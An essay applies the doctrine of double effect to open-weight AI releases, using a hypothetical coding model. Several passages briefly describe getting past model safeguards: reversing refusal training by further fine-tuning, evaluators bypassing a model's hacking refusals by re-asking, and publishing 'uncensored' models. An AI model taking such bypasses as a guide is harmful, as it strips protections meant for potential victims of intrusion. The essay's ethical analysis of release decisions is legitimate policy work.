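# Double effect as a checklist for releasing open-weight AI models

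## What are the four conditions of double effect, and what does releasing model weights involve?

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy about acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing something good, even if causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. Catholic theologians developed the doctrine, and philosophers and doctors have since applied it to pain relief for the dying, risky surgery and bombing that kills civilians. In its usual modern form, an act must meet four conditions to be permissible.

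AI developers face a similar decision when they consider publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. They know beforehand that if anyone can download a capable model, many people will use it well and some will use it to do harm. The four conditions have a long literature, and writers on dual-use research (research that can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes) have already drawn on double effect. But almost nothing has been written about applying the conditions to open weights, and testing a release against all four appears to be new.

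### From Aquinas to the modern conditions

Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, usually gets the credit for the idea of double effect. In the *Summa Theologica*, he asked whether a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. Augustine had said no, believing that private self-defence always involved inordinate self-love. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Aquinas replied that a single act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. Self-defence can both save the defender's life and kill the attacker. The act is lawful if the defender intends only to save their own life and uses no more force than necessary.

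That proviso tests necessity by comparing the force someone used with the force the situation required. The modern fourth condition instead requires the good to be important enough to justify permitting the harm at all.

Scholars disagree about how much of the modern doctrine the passage contains, and the answer depends on what Aquinas meant by "intend". If he meant only the final goal of an action, a defender could choose the attacker's death as a means of staying alive, so long as he did not want it for its own sake. The modern doctrine forbids that. Vicente Alonso defended this reading of Aquinas in a 1937 dissertation. The Jesuit theologian Mangan replied in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949) that Aquinas also writes of public officials who "intend" to kill for the common good. He argued that killing is a means there, so the word must cover means as well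 as ends. The argument is good, though Mangan admits that the text is not entirely clear.

Kaczor (1998), in *Double-Effect Reasoning*, argues that the doctrine changed in character between Aquinas's treatment of self-defence and the later manuals of moral theology. Rovie (2006), in *Reevaluating Double Effect*, also finds today's version quite different from the original. He traces it through the Salmanticenses, a group of Carmelite theologians at Salamanca, to the Jesuit Jean Pierre Gury, who applied it to the whole of moral theology in the mid-nineteenth century. A developer who uses the four conditions is therefore using the manuals' version and cannot cite Aquinas as the authority for each condition.

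The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two traditional formulations of double effect, one from F. J. Connell's entry in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* and one from Mangan.

| Condition | *New Catholic Encyclopedia* (1967) | Mangan (1949) |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | "The act itself must be morally good or at least indifferent" | The action must "in itself from its very object be good or at least indifferent" |
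| Right intention | "The agent may not positively will the bad effect but may permit it"; an agent who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so | "that the good effect and not the evil effect be intended" |
| Concurrence | The good effect must flow from the action "at least as immediately" as the bad one, in the order of causes though not necessarily in time | "that the good effect be not produced by means of the evil effect" |
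| Proportionality | The good has to be "sufficiently desirable to compensate" for the harm that the agent lets happen | "that there be a proportionately grave reason for permitting the evil effect" |

The third condition is often called "concurrence," though neither wording uses that term. It requires the good and bad effects to come from the same act, alongside each other. If the good effect happens only because the bad one happened first, the agent has used a bad means to a good end.

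The two columns mostly agree, but they differ in two ways that matter for a developer. Connell's second condition, unlike Mangan's, includes an instruction to take the harmless route where one exists. Later writers have tended to make harm minimisation a separate requirement. In the third condition, Mangan forbids only that the bad effect be the means to the good one, whereas Connell requires the good effect to follow from the action "at least as immediately" as the bad. A benefit that arrives through a long chain of events might fail Connell's test even when the harm plays no part in the chain. Connell evidently did not intend this, since he goes on to explain that the good must come from the action and not from the bad effect. Still, the benefits of a published model depend on many other people's work, so someone who read Connell's wording strictly could reach a different verdict from someone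 who read Mangan.

### Intending a harm and foreseeing it

Philosophers usually explain the second and third conditions with an example of two wartime pilots. The terror bomber attacks civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Both pilots are equally certain that civilians will die, and the same number die in each case. On the common view, the terror bomber acts impermissibly and the tactical bomber may act permissibly.

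The two bombers differ in whether their plans need the deaths. If every civilian had left town the night before, the terror bomber's raid would have failed, because the enemy's morale would have held, but the tactical bomber's raid would have gone just as well. So a person intends a harm when the plan needs it, as a goal or as a step towards the goal, and merely foresees it when the plan would work as well without it. The tactical bomber may be quite sure that people will die and still not intend their deaths. Connell's entry, which The Evangelization Station's *Principle of Double Effect* reprints, applies the third condition to terror bombing. It says that bombing noncombatants so that a demoralised enemy sues for peace uses a bad means to a good end, however much everyone wants peace.

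Not intending a harm is never enough on its own to justify causing it. A doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine might intend only relief, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, double effect would not excuse that doctor. The harm is out of all proportion to the good, and gentler treatments exist. The tactical bomber also has duties that the textbook example leaves out. Customary humanitarian law requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and to give them effective advance warning unless circumstances rule it out. The four conditions don't include a duty to warn, so an agent can satisfy all four and still neglect a duty that comes from somewhere else.

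An act that meets the four conditions is permitted but not required. Mangan's formula describes what a person "may licitly perform", so the agent is also free not to do it. Another course may be better, but the conditions don't rank the options.

The consequence of failing a condition depends on the version of the doctrine. The traditional Catholic version absolutely prohibits causing an innocent person's death as a means. Secular philosophers often hold a looser version, in which a harm that serves as a means needs a stronger justification than the same harm as a side effect. Under that version, a release that fails the third condition could still be justified, so a laboratory that adopted the conditions as a release policy would have to say in advance which version it meant.

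It should also expect disagreement. Mangan, who thought the principle perfectly valid, called it "not an inflexible rule or mathematical formula" and said that moralists who apply it to identical cases often reach opposite conclusions. Critics have used that observation to argue that the conditions are too elastic to settle anything.

### What publishing the weights changes

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful output, and they then determine how it responds to users. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, has nearly three trillion of them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model gives users the weights themselves.

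People who download a model's weights can run and change the model, but the weights alone don't let them rebuild it from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

Open weights still offer users several benefits, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). An organisation can host the model privately, so no data goes back to the developer. It can adapt the model to a particular task, and it pays only for computing. No other company can alter or retire the organisation's copy. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also needs access to weights.

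A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up control of the model. A company that runs a closed model can monitor how people use it, screen requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, ban users who break the rules, fix weaknesses as they are found, and switch the model off if things go badly. All of this depends on requests passing through the company's machines. When the model runs on somebody else's computer, the safeguards on the company's service don't apply, and the company can't see what the model is doing.

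One kind of safeguard remains in the weights after release, which is the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse this way. AISI had little need to do so in its own tests of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

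The developer also cannot take the release back. It can delete its own copy and publish a better-guarded successor, but the copies other people have downloaded will still work, and their owners can pass them on. AISI describes "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" where a model has dangerous capabilities. A decision to publish weights therefore cannot be reversed if it proves wrong, while a laboratory that wrongly withholds them can publish them later, losing the good they would have done in the meantime.

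As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese laboratories, and Amazon is now the leading American publisher. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with models they keep private. The gap also varies with the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored above every closed model but one on a different index in October. Yet on the longest tasks in a private test set that Amazon (2026) uses, Ergo solved about 20% and Kimi 13%, against 73% for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2. For hacking, AISI put the lag in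 July at four to seven months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts it at six to seven. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

### A laboratory with a coding model

A hypothetical laboratory has trained a strong coding model, about as good as the best open-weight models now available, and is deciding whether to publish the weights. Its staff want programmers and small companies to be able to run the model on their own machines. They also want security teams to have it, because a model that understands code well can find flaws before criminals do. They expect some people to use it for computer intrusion, which means exploiting a flaw in someone else's system to get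 in, but they don't know who the intruders will be or how many. Defense and intrusion require largely the same skills, so the laboratory cannot simply remove one ability and keep the other. It would be glad if no break-ins happened. Instead of publishing now, it could wait, offer the model only through its own service, or publish a version with weaker hacking skills.

Real developers have faced similar decisions. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot went further in October. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot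 releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, K3. The precaution had an effect, but the company still published a model far better at breaking into software than its last one.

In the invented case, the act is publishing the weights, the good effect is the useful work people do with the model, and the bad effect is the intrusions. The comparison with the two bombers is imperfect because each pilot drops the bombs that kill, whereas the laboratory's release leads to an intrusion only if somebody else downloads the model and decides to attack.

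## Does the doctrine apply when the harm is done by someone else?

Other people would commit the break-ins that worry the coding laboratory. If only those people are responsible for them, the laboratory has no bad effect to justify, and the four conditions do not apply.

Uniacke (2013), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use*, examined this problem in life sciences research, where a published result might advance medicine and also help someone produce a bioweapon. She concludes that decisions about such research are not standard cases of double effect, but she also thinks researchers can be accountable for what other people do with their work. Her reasons apply fairly well to model weights.

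### Uniacke's three cases

In the standard case Uniacke describes, a driver's brakes fail on a hill. Oncoming traffic and children on a crossing are straight ahead. The driver can miss them only by swerving left, where a pedestrian has just stepped off the kerb. The driver foresees hitting the pedestrian but doesn't intend it. The harm is almost certain, the driver can't avoid it, and it comes directly from the swerve.

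Publishing research is different in all these respects. Researchers often can't tell how likely misuse is, partly because it depends on somebody else's decision. That is why Uniacke denies that dual-use dilemmas are paradigm instances of double effect. She sets aside another obvious difference, that the driver has a second to choose and the researcher has months. Doctors and military planners apply the doctrine to many unhurried decisions.

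A case can be unusual and still fall under the doctrine, so Uniacke asks whether double effect can ever cover harm that another person does. She tries three examples:

- **The jostled pedestrian.** The driver swerves as before, but hits the pedestrian only because somebody else jostles him into the car's path.
- **The Gestapo threat.** The Gestapo will torture or kill an innocent hostage unless a woman tells them where a Jewish family is hiding. She refuses, foreseeing what they will do to the hostage.
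- **The bartender.** Someone takes a job behind a bar, knowing that even a careful bartender will almost certainly one day serve a customer who then drives drunk and may kill someone.

Uniacke sees no reason in principle why the doctrine should not apply to all three examples. An intervening agent, meaning a person whose free choice comes between the act and the harm, does not by itself take a case outside double effect. She doesn't claim that this settles the matter for dual use, because each example differs from it. The driver's own car hits the jostled pedestrian. The woman who refuses the Gestapo only declines to act, and her silence gives them no means of hurting anyone. The bartender takes on a continuing job, while a researcher makes a single decision to publish. Otherwise these two cases are alike, because in both someone supplies a thing that helps to bring about harm, and the harm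 follows indirectly through another person's choice. Uniacke therefore thinks the bartender example probably comes closest to dual use.

She puts most weight on the fact that the agent helps the wrongdoer. The bartender enables the customer to drive drunk, and the driver who swerves enables the person who jostles. A full description of the bad effect in these cases has to include helping somebody do wrong. The same is true of a researcher whose paper helps a terrorist, but not of the woman who kept silent.

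Uniacke does not discuss AI, but the coding laboratory resembles the bartender in one further way. Neither can tell which customer will cause harm, but with enough customers each can be nearly sure that someone will. A paper on a virus might never be read by anyone malicious, whereas several malicious people will very probably use a popular model with strong hacking skills. On this point, releasing the model is closer to the standard case than most of the research Uniacke had in mind. However, a bartender can watch customers drink and refuse them another, while a laboratory can't monitor users or cut them off once the weights are out.

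### When one person answers for another's wrongdoing

People who meet the four conditions are still responsible for the harm they foresee. According to Uniacke, people who rely on the doctrine must take the bad effect seriously when they decide, must be able to justify having caused it, and must achieve the good effect without the bad one if they can. She then asks when this kind of responsibility extends to harm that someone else does.

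On Uniacke's account, I am responsible for the bad effect of another person's act if, when I act, I can reasonably foresee that the person will bring it about, and my act gives that person the means or opportunity. She doesn't say that both conditions are necessary. Some people would also hold the silent woman responsible for the hostage, but Uniacke doesn't take up that dispute. Most writing on dual use concentrates on whether misuse is foreseeable. Uniacke thinks it has neglected the supply of means, which in her view is a strong contribution to the harm even when the harm is indirect.

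People who accept double effect generally hold that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to prevent harm. A passer-by who sees a burglary has only the weaker duty. Someone who lent the burglar a key, with good reason to expect a burglary, is in a different position because the burglary depends partly on what they did. Uniacke argues that the duty not to do harm extends to not giving others the means to do it, and she calls this a strong but not absolute obligation. Anyone who has supplied the means also has a stricter duty than a bystander to stop the wrongdoing or limit its effects. A laboratory that publishes weights would have to fulfil most of that duty before release, while it still controls the model.

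Read loosely, the two conditions are broad enough to cover anyone who sells kitchen knives, since some buyer will eventually stab someone. Uniacke doesn't say how probable the harm has to be or how much the means has to contribute to it. Miller, in another chapter of the same book, defends a narrower "no means to harm" principle, which forbids foreseeably giving others the means to do great harm intentionally, assuming they will do it if they get the chance. Other considerations can override the principle, as when a government arms its police. Miller also excludes old ways of hurting people, such as hitting them with a baseball bat, from the idea of dual-use research. Miller's principle might not cover a model that only sped up petty fraud, but it would cover one that let amateurs shut down hospitals. The coding laboratory would have to find out which of these its own model more closely resembled.

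Forge, in *Responsible Dual Use*, agrees that scientists answer for what they foresee as well as what they intend. He also concedes that providing the means to harm is not the same as harming, and that treating them alike needs a further argument. He believes he has one for weapons research, where the whole purpose of the product is to hurt people. Most uses of a coding model are harmless, so that argument doesn't apply to it. Uniacke gives good reason to think that the laboratory must count the intrusions when it decides whether to release the model, but it is less certain how strict the resulting duty is.

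She ends by questioning whether anyone needs double effect to reach these conclusions. Neither condition mentions intention or proportionality, so a laboratory could accept both and ignore the doctrine. But the two conditions establish only that the intrusions are effects of the release. The laboratory would still need a way to decide whether it may cause them, and the doctrine's four conditions offer one.

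### Briggle and Hähnel on dual use

Other writers accept the link with double effect more readily. *Double Effect and Dual Use* (Briggle, 2005) defines dual use in the doctrine's own terms, as any activity, object or body of knowledge that people intend for good but that has foreseeable bad consequences. On this definition, misuse is one of the effects, whoever causes it. The definition misses a difference between two of Briggle's examples, the American bombing of Iraqi power stations in 1991, which affected civilians as well as the army, and biological research that terrorists might exploit. The bombing itself cut off the electricity, whereas the research becomes a weapon only if someone chooses to make one. Uniacke explains this difference better.

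Briggle is more helpful on how little the test of intention settles. If someone sets out to engineer a deadlier pathogen, others should obviously step in. Most dual-use research is hard to judge because the researchers mean well, so the judgment depends almost entirely on proportionality. He grants that risk assessment and scenario building guide practical decisions better than double-effect reasoning does, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the doctrine as a checklist. Briggle also repeats the philosopher Stanley Rosen's remark that the only secure protection against science would be to abolish it. Almost any knowledge can be used to do harm, so the possibility of misuse alone can't justify forbidding publication.

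Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, suggests that dual use may be a particular form of double effect, but lists several differences. Dual-use decisions tend to involve groups more than individuals, they raise legal and political questions, and they depend on probabilities. In the extreme case, where nobody knows what the technology could do, Hähnel thinks the only clear obligation is to stay out of the research.

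Parts of Hähnel's list rest on a misreading of Uniacke. He treats the dilemma as departing from double effect because the person facing it does not intend the misuse, but the doctrine requires that the harm be unintended. He also quotes, as a difference, her remark that the question is whether an act is permissible, not whether it is obligatory, when she was pointing out a similarity. Without those items, the doctrine fits the dilemma more closely than he suggests, and the real difficulties are uncertainty and the number of people involved.

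Hähnel's account of risk adds to both difficulties. He distinguishes direct misuse, in which someone uses a technology to do harm, from "higher-order" risk, in which the technology helps people find or create other dangerous things. Large language models pose both kinds of risk. An intruder who gets the coding model to write an attack is misusing it directly. A programmer who uses it to build a hacking tool and sells the tool to criminals puts at least two agents between the laboratory and the victim. The laboratory still supplied part of the means, but the eventual harm would be harder for it to foresee. Hähnel proposes sorting misuse by how direct the risk is, who commits the misuse and who suffers from it.

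### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral theology has a separate set of principles for people who help others do wrong. Theologians call this help "cooperation", and they developed their rules from everyday cases, such as a servant carrying his master's letters to a mistress. In *The Principle of Cooperation*, Keenan and Kopfensteiner (1995) explain the main distinctions for Catholic hospitals planning to merge with hospitals that offer procedures the Church forbids.

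Cooperation is formal when the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose, and formal cooperation is always wrong. Denying the purpose isn't always a defence. In the encyclopedia entry *Sin, Cooperation in*, Klueg gives the example of someone who fetches and sets up a ladder at a burglar's request. The help has no other point in the circumstances, so the helper can't reasonably deny having a part in the burglar's intention. Cooperation is material when the helper doesn't want the wrong done and the help has other uses. For example, a shopkeeper who sells whiskey may contribute to a customer's drunkenness without intending it.

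Material cooperation is immediate when the helper joins in the wrongful act, and mediate when the helper only supplies something towards it. Mediate cooperation can be more or less proximate to the act. The right-hand column of this table extends these categories to software by analogy, since the theologians were not writing about it.

| Kind of cooperation | Traditional example | Possible counterpart for a coding model |
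|---|---|---|
| Formal | Setting up a ladder at a burglar's request | Training a model to order for a criminal gang |
| Immediate material | A nurse performing the forbidden operation, though unwilling | Staff carrying out part of an attack under threat |
| Mediate and proximate | An anaesthetist assisting the surgeon | Answering a request that plainly comes from an intruder |
| Mediate and remote | A nurse preparing the instruments | Publishing general research on training coding models |

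Immediate cooperation is wrong, though Keenan and Kopfensteiner allow an exception in some cases of duress. Mediate cooperation may be permissible for a sufficiently serious reason. The closer the help is to the wrongdoing, and the harder that help would be to get elsewhere, the more serious the reason must be.

Oderberg (2017), in *Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality*, explains closeness in terms of causal steps. In his example, one man sets up a roadblock so that a terrorist can plant a bomb. The roadblock may go up weeks earlier and far from the explosion, but almost nothing else has to happen for the attack to succeed, so the man's help is highly proximate. Oderberg adds that closeness is always relative, and he counts an anaesthetist as more remote than the person who hands the surgeon an instrument but less remote than whoever brings the patient a meal beforehand.

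The coding laboratory's cooperation would be material, because it wants no break-ins, and mediate, because it only supplies a tool. How close the cooperation is would depend on the user. If a novice downloads the model, gets past its refusals and has it do the skilled work, few steps separate the release from the break-in, even if the break-in happens a year later. If an experienced intruder uses it to tidy up some code, the contribution is remote. The help would also be fairly easy to replace, since comparable open-weight models are already available, and Klueg and Oderberg would both accept a less weighty reason for the release because of that. A laboratory whose model was clearly ahead of the others would need a weightier reason.

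Theologians disagree about whether cooperation is a separate principle from double effect. Keenan and Kopfensteiner say that double effect concerns a single agent, without whose act the harm would not occur, while cooperation concerns two agents, one of whom "already does or will do wrong independently of the cooperator". They think the principle of cooperation is mainly meant to guide people in limiting their part in wrongdoing that will go on anyway. Klueg and Oderberg treat permissible material cooperation as an application of double effect. Oderberg uses the usual four conditions and considers closeness and replaceability when assessing proportionality.

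Keenan and Kopfensteiner separate double effect from cooperation too sharply, since Uniacke's bartender example shows that double effect can handle two agents. But their point about independence is useful, because a release reaches two groups of wrongdoers. Some people already break into computers and will use the new model as another tool. Others lack the skill, or have never seriously considered it, and start because the model makes it easy. Klueg says cooperation "presupposes the other's evil will", which describes the established intruders but not the new ones. A laboratory that thought only about cooperation would tend to overlook the people its release had turned into intruders. Oderberg's approach suits a release better, because it considers all the harm and uses the grades of cooperation to decide how strong the justification must be.

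The grades are open to dispute, especially the allowance for help that is available elsewhere. *An ethical defense of safer supply* describes the philosopher Gregory Mellema's analysis, on which someone who sells a gun to a murderer is complicit even if the buyer could have found another seller or used a kitchen knife. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, also doubts the excuse that somebody else would have done it. In 2012 the leading researchers on a dangerous form of bird flu agreed to stop certain experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. Douglas argues that a delay of that length could be enough to develop regulations or defences. Even where one group's restraint changes nothing, its members may have reason not to join a collective that wrongfully enables misuse. These objections don't refute Oderberg, who says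 only that replaceable help needs a less serious reason, but they do mean that the coding laboratory can't dismiss the intrusions on the grounds that other models exist.

Some secular philosophers grade complicity by factors that the theologians don't name. Lepora and Goodin, whose account appears in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, hold that a person can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong, without sharing the wrongdoer's aim. They ask how central and how close the contribution was, and whether the contributor could reverse it. Publishing a model's weights is hard to reverse. In *Living a Christian Life*, the theologian Germain Grisez imagines a gun-shop owner who learns that a regular customer is a contract killer. If the owner keeps selling to the killer for profit, the cooperation is still only material, but Grisez thinks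 it could hardly be justified. A developer that learned the same about a user after publishing its weights would have no way to stop supplying that user.

### Does responsibility follow control?

Many supporters of open weights would say that this puts too much responsibility on the developer. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, makes this case in *Responsibility follows control* (2026), arguing that when AI causes harm, the people who controlled the relevant choices should answer for it. One company makes most of those choices for a closed model, but open weights divide them among several parties. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A website that hosts the files decides what checks to run on them. The company that builds a product decides what data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Users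 answer for deliberate misuse.

Buytaert compares this with his own project, Drupal. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, and the project is not responsible merely because the site uses its code. The project is responsible for how it handles security flaws, since it decides when to announce them and gives site owners the chance to update.

He still expects developers to think about whether to release a model. If a model made catastrophic harm much easier, he writes, publishing it could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. He would let a government block publication only on clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or similarly widespread harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Ordinary fraud and abuse would not qualify. As of July 2026, he had seen no public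 evidence that any open-weight model had crossed that threshold.

Buytaert and Uniacke both use the example of a bar. Buytaert notes that many American states can hold a bar liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. That liability depends on whether the staff could see the customer was drunk and could refuse to serve them. Uniacke's bartender has taken due care but must still take into account the customer who will drive home drunk. Buytaert is mostly concerned with who should carry which obligations and who should answer afterwards, while Uniacke is concerned with what a person must consider before acting. A developer could accept Buytaert's division of liability and still owe the justification Uniacke asks for.

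The control view works well for accidents. Suppose a small company connects the coding model to its customer database and lets it delete records without approval. Uniacke's conditions might well apply to the laboratory too, since some careless use is foreseeable and the model is the means. But the company could have prevented the loss by changing one setting, and it seems right for most of the responsibility to fall on the company.

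Deliberate intrusion is harder to divide up in this way. An intruder who runs the weights on a private machine is also the builder, so there are none of the approval steps or activity logs that a responsible builder would add. Apart from the website that hosted the files and the victim's own defences, only the intruder and the laboratory had control. So for the harm that worries the laboratory most, Buytaert's principle leads back to the decision to release.

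Douglas reaches a similar result by considering a division of moral labour. Lawyers may fight for their own clients because judges and other institutions look after the fairness of the whole system. In the same way, scientists might concentrate on research and leave misuse to regulators. Douglas finds this the best defence of leaving misuse to others, but thinks it fails when the others aren't doing their share and when the risk of misuse is clear and severe, since in the second case a quick assessment by the scientists would take little effort and might prevent a disaster. The laboratory can therefore reasonably leave database permissions to companies that take them seriously, but it can't rely on intruders to restrain themselves.

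Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) observes that different people can act at each stage of dual-use research but "none can claim full control", and asks who is in a position to notice a risk and what they are able or willing to do about it. Before a release, the coding laboratory's staff know most about what the model can do, and only they can still withhold it. The intruder's guilt doesn't reduce what the staff have to justify, any more than the drunk driver's guilt would excuse a careless bartender. They have to count the break-ins among the effects of publishing, along with the work of the programmers and security teams they hope to help.

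## Is publishing model weights a permissible kind of act?

The first condition is that the act itself must be good or at least neutral. The doctrine can't justify a bad act however much good it does, so this condition comes before any weighing of break-ins against benefits. The coding laboratory's release meets it, as do nearly all releases of general-purpose models. The condition matters more for models that somebody has built or altered to do harm.

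### The moral object

In physical terms, publishing a model's weights means copying a large file to a public server. That description doesn't help us judge the act, because the same copying could publish a cancer-screening model or a stolen diary. The Catholic tradition uses a fuller description, the act's "moral object". *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness* (Cataldo, 2022) defines this as the moral content that makes an act the kind of act it is, and gives theft, self-defence, murder and lying as examples.

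Cataldo distinguishes an act's object from the agent's intention and the circumstances. An act is good only if all three are good, and a defect in any one makes it bad. For example, giving money to a hospital has a good object, but a donor who gives it to hush up a patient's complaint has a bad intention.

The doctrine of double effect doesn't include a list of wrong kinds of act. The encyclopedia entry *Double Effect, Principle of* calls the first two conditions general rules of morality and says only the other two are specific to double effect. Mangan notes that some moralists take one or another condition for granted and state only two or three. As Murphy (2013) explains most clearly in *The Principle of Double Effect*, the doctrine assumes that some kinds of act are wrong but can't show which ones. A laboratory that wants to use the permissible-act condition as a checklist item therefore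 has to supply its own list of wrong acts, from ethics or from law.

### Why philosophers find the condition obscure

Khatchadourian (1988) wrote of an act being "good in itself" and added "whatever that may mean". Gerry Hughes, a critic whom Murphy answers, has two more specific objections. He doesn't see how a kind of act can have a moral quality apart from any particular instance, or how anyone decides which kind a particular act belongs to, since every act fits several descriptions.

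Murphy answers the first complaint with examples such as rape and enslavement, which are wrong whatever the context. On the second, he admits that identifying the kind of act can be difficult, but thinks that some description must be the right one. People may commit genocide in many different ways, for example, but "carrying out genocide" is still the correct description of what they are doing. The first reply is convincing, but the second helps less with something as new as publishing weights, because a developer who chooses how to describe the act may come close to deciding whether it is permissible.

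The first condition also seems to repeat the second, because it requires a description of the act, and that description already includes some intention. Without any intention, Murphy says, an act is only a physical movement, which nobody can judge morally. He separates the two conditions using the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's distinction between acting intentionally and acting with a further intention. He imagines swinging a sledgehammer at a windowpane to kill a wasp. Even if he only wanted the wasp dead, he broke the window intentionally, because hitting glass with a sledgehammer is the kind of act that breaks it. On this account, the first condition covers the aim built into the kind of act, and the second covers whatever the agent hopes to achieve by it. In *Taking Aim at the Principle of Double Effect*, his reply to Khatchadourian, Keenan similarly says that self-defence was the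 object of the act in Aquinas's case and the attacker's death only a possible effect.

Catholic writers also disagree about how much of an act's object is intention. In the encyclical *Veritatis Splendor* (1993), John Paul II wrote that one must take the perspective of the acting person to grasp the object. Many readers think this rules out defining an act by its physical structure. Crawford, in *Experience of Nature*, questions whether that perspective is only a matter of intention. If it were, a developer could satisfy the first condition just by reporting what it intended. Murphy's account is more useful for a checklist because outsiders can examine what someone built a tool to do.

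He also requires that the bad effect come from the act's setting, not from the kind of act it is. There must be a plausible description of the act and its typical outcome that mentions only the good outcome, such as "giving morphine to relieve pain." Blowing up a judge's car with the judge's family inside has no such description, even if the bomber wanted only the judge dead, because a car bomb kills whoever is in the car.

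It can be hard to separate an act from its setting. Murphy says that crushing a fetus's skull to save the mother is killing it, given how human bodies work. He says removing the womb is not killing it, since the fetus dies only because medical technology can't save it. A critic could reasonably ask why physiology counts as part of the act and the state of medicine as part of the setting. The same problem arises with models, because somebody has to type a request before a model does any harm. If every dependence on the setting counted as an excuse, no release could ever fail this test, so what the developer built the model to do has to count as part of the act.

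### Four kinds of release

| Release | Example | What the model is for | First condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language model | OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) | Producing text for many tasks | Passes |
| Biological design model | The Arc Institute's Evo 2 (2025) | Analysing and designing DNA sequences | Passes |
| Language model with its refusals removed | Eric Hartford's "uncensored" WizardLM (2023) | Answering requests that the original declined | Usually passes, but narrowly |
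| Image model tuned to make sexual images of real people | Variants shared on the website Civitai | Making such images without the person's consent | Fails |

OpenAI released GPT-2, which could write news articles and stories, in stages because it was worried about misuse. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020) recounts that the company published the largest version in November 2019. Publishing a program that writes text is a neutral kind of act, so the release meets this condition. Releasing Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro meets it for the same reason, although that model is far better at breaking into software. Greater skill can make the effects of a release much worse without changing the kind of act.

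The coding laboratory can also use an argument from computer security. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), security researchers overwhelmingly support developing dual-use tools, partly because the same functions that people can misuse also protect dissidents, journalists and victims. That is a good reason to deny that such tools are bad in themselves, but the paper acknowledges that whether to release a particular tool depends on context.

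Murphy adds that the bad effect should not be highly probable, unless the setting partly explains the high probability. Some misuse of a popular coding model is almost certain, but this is because many different kinds of people download it, so the laboratory still meets the condition.

Evo 2 is more specialised. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained it on DNA from across the living world and published the weights. To guard against misuse, its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The release would have met the first condition without this precaution, since helping biologists to read and design DNA is good. A model tuned specifically to make human diseases more dangerous would be much harder to classify, because vaccine researchers might have a use for it but it would typically design worse diseases.

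Removing a model's refusals is the hardest of the four to judge. Hartford, an independent developer, argued that people with different values should be able to have models that suit them, and that a computer's owner should decide what it does. Refusals also block some harmless requests, such as those from novelists writing about crime. In 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had altered to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Few people outside that government would call this alteration a bad kind of act, so removing refusals can't be wrong in itself.

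A developer who removes all of a model's refusals is in a weaker position. Like Murphy's car bomber, who can't claim to have targeted only the judge, this developer can't claim to have removed only the overcautious refusals. The developer has also deliberately restored help with harmful requests. Still, a security tester and an intruder may ask for the same help, so the altered model has a plausible harmless use. If the developer removed only the refusals that protect children from sexual abuse, the release could not be described as serving a harmless use, and it would fail this condition.

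The fourth kind is common. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the 2,000 variants examined closely, 96% targeted women. Hawkins and colleagues judged each variant's purpose from its name, tags and description, without generating any images. Many listings indicated sexual use, which the hosting sites forbid.

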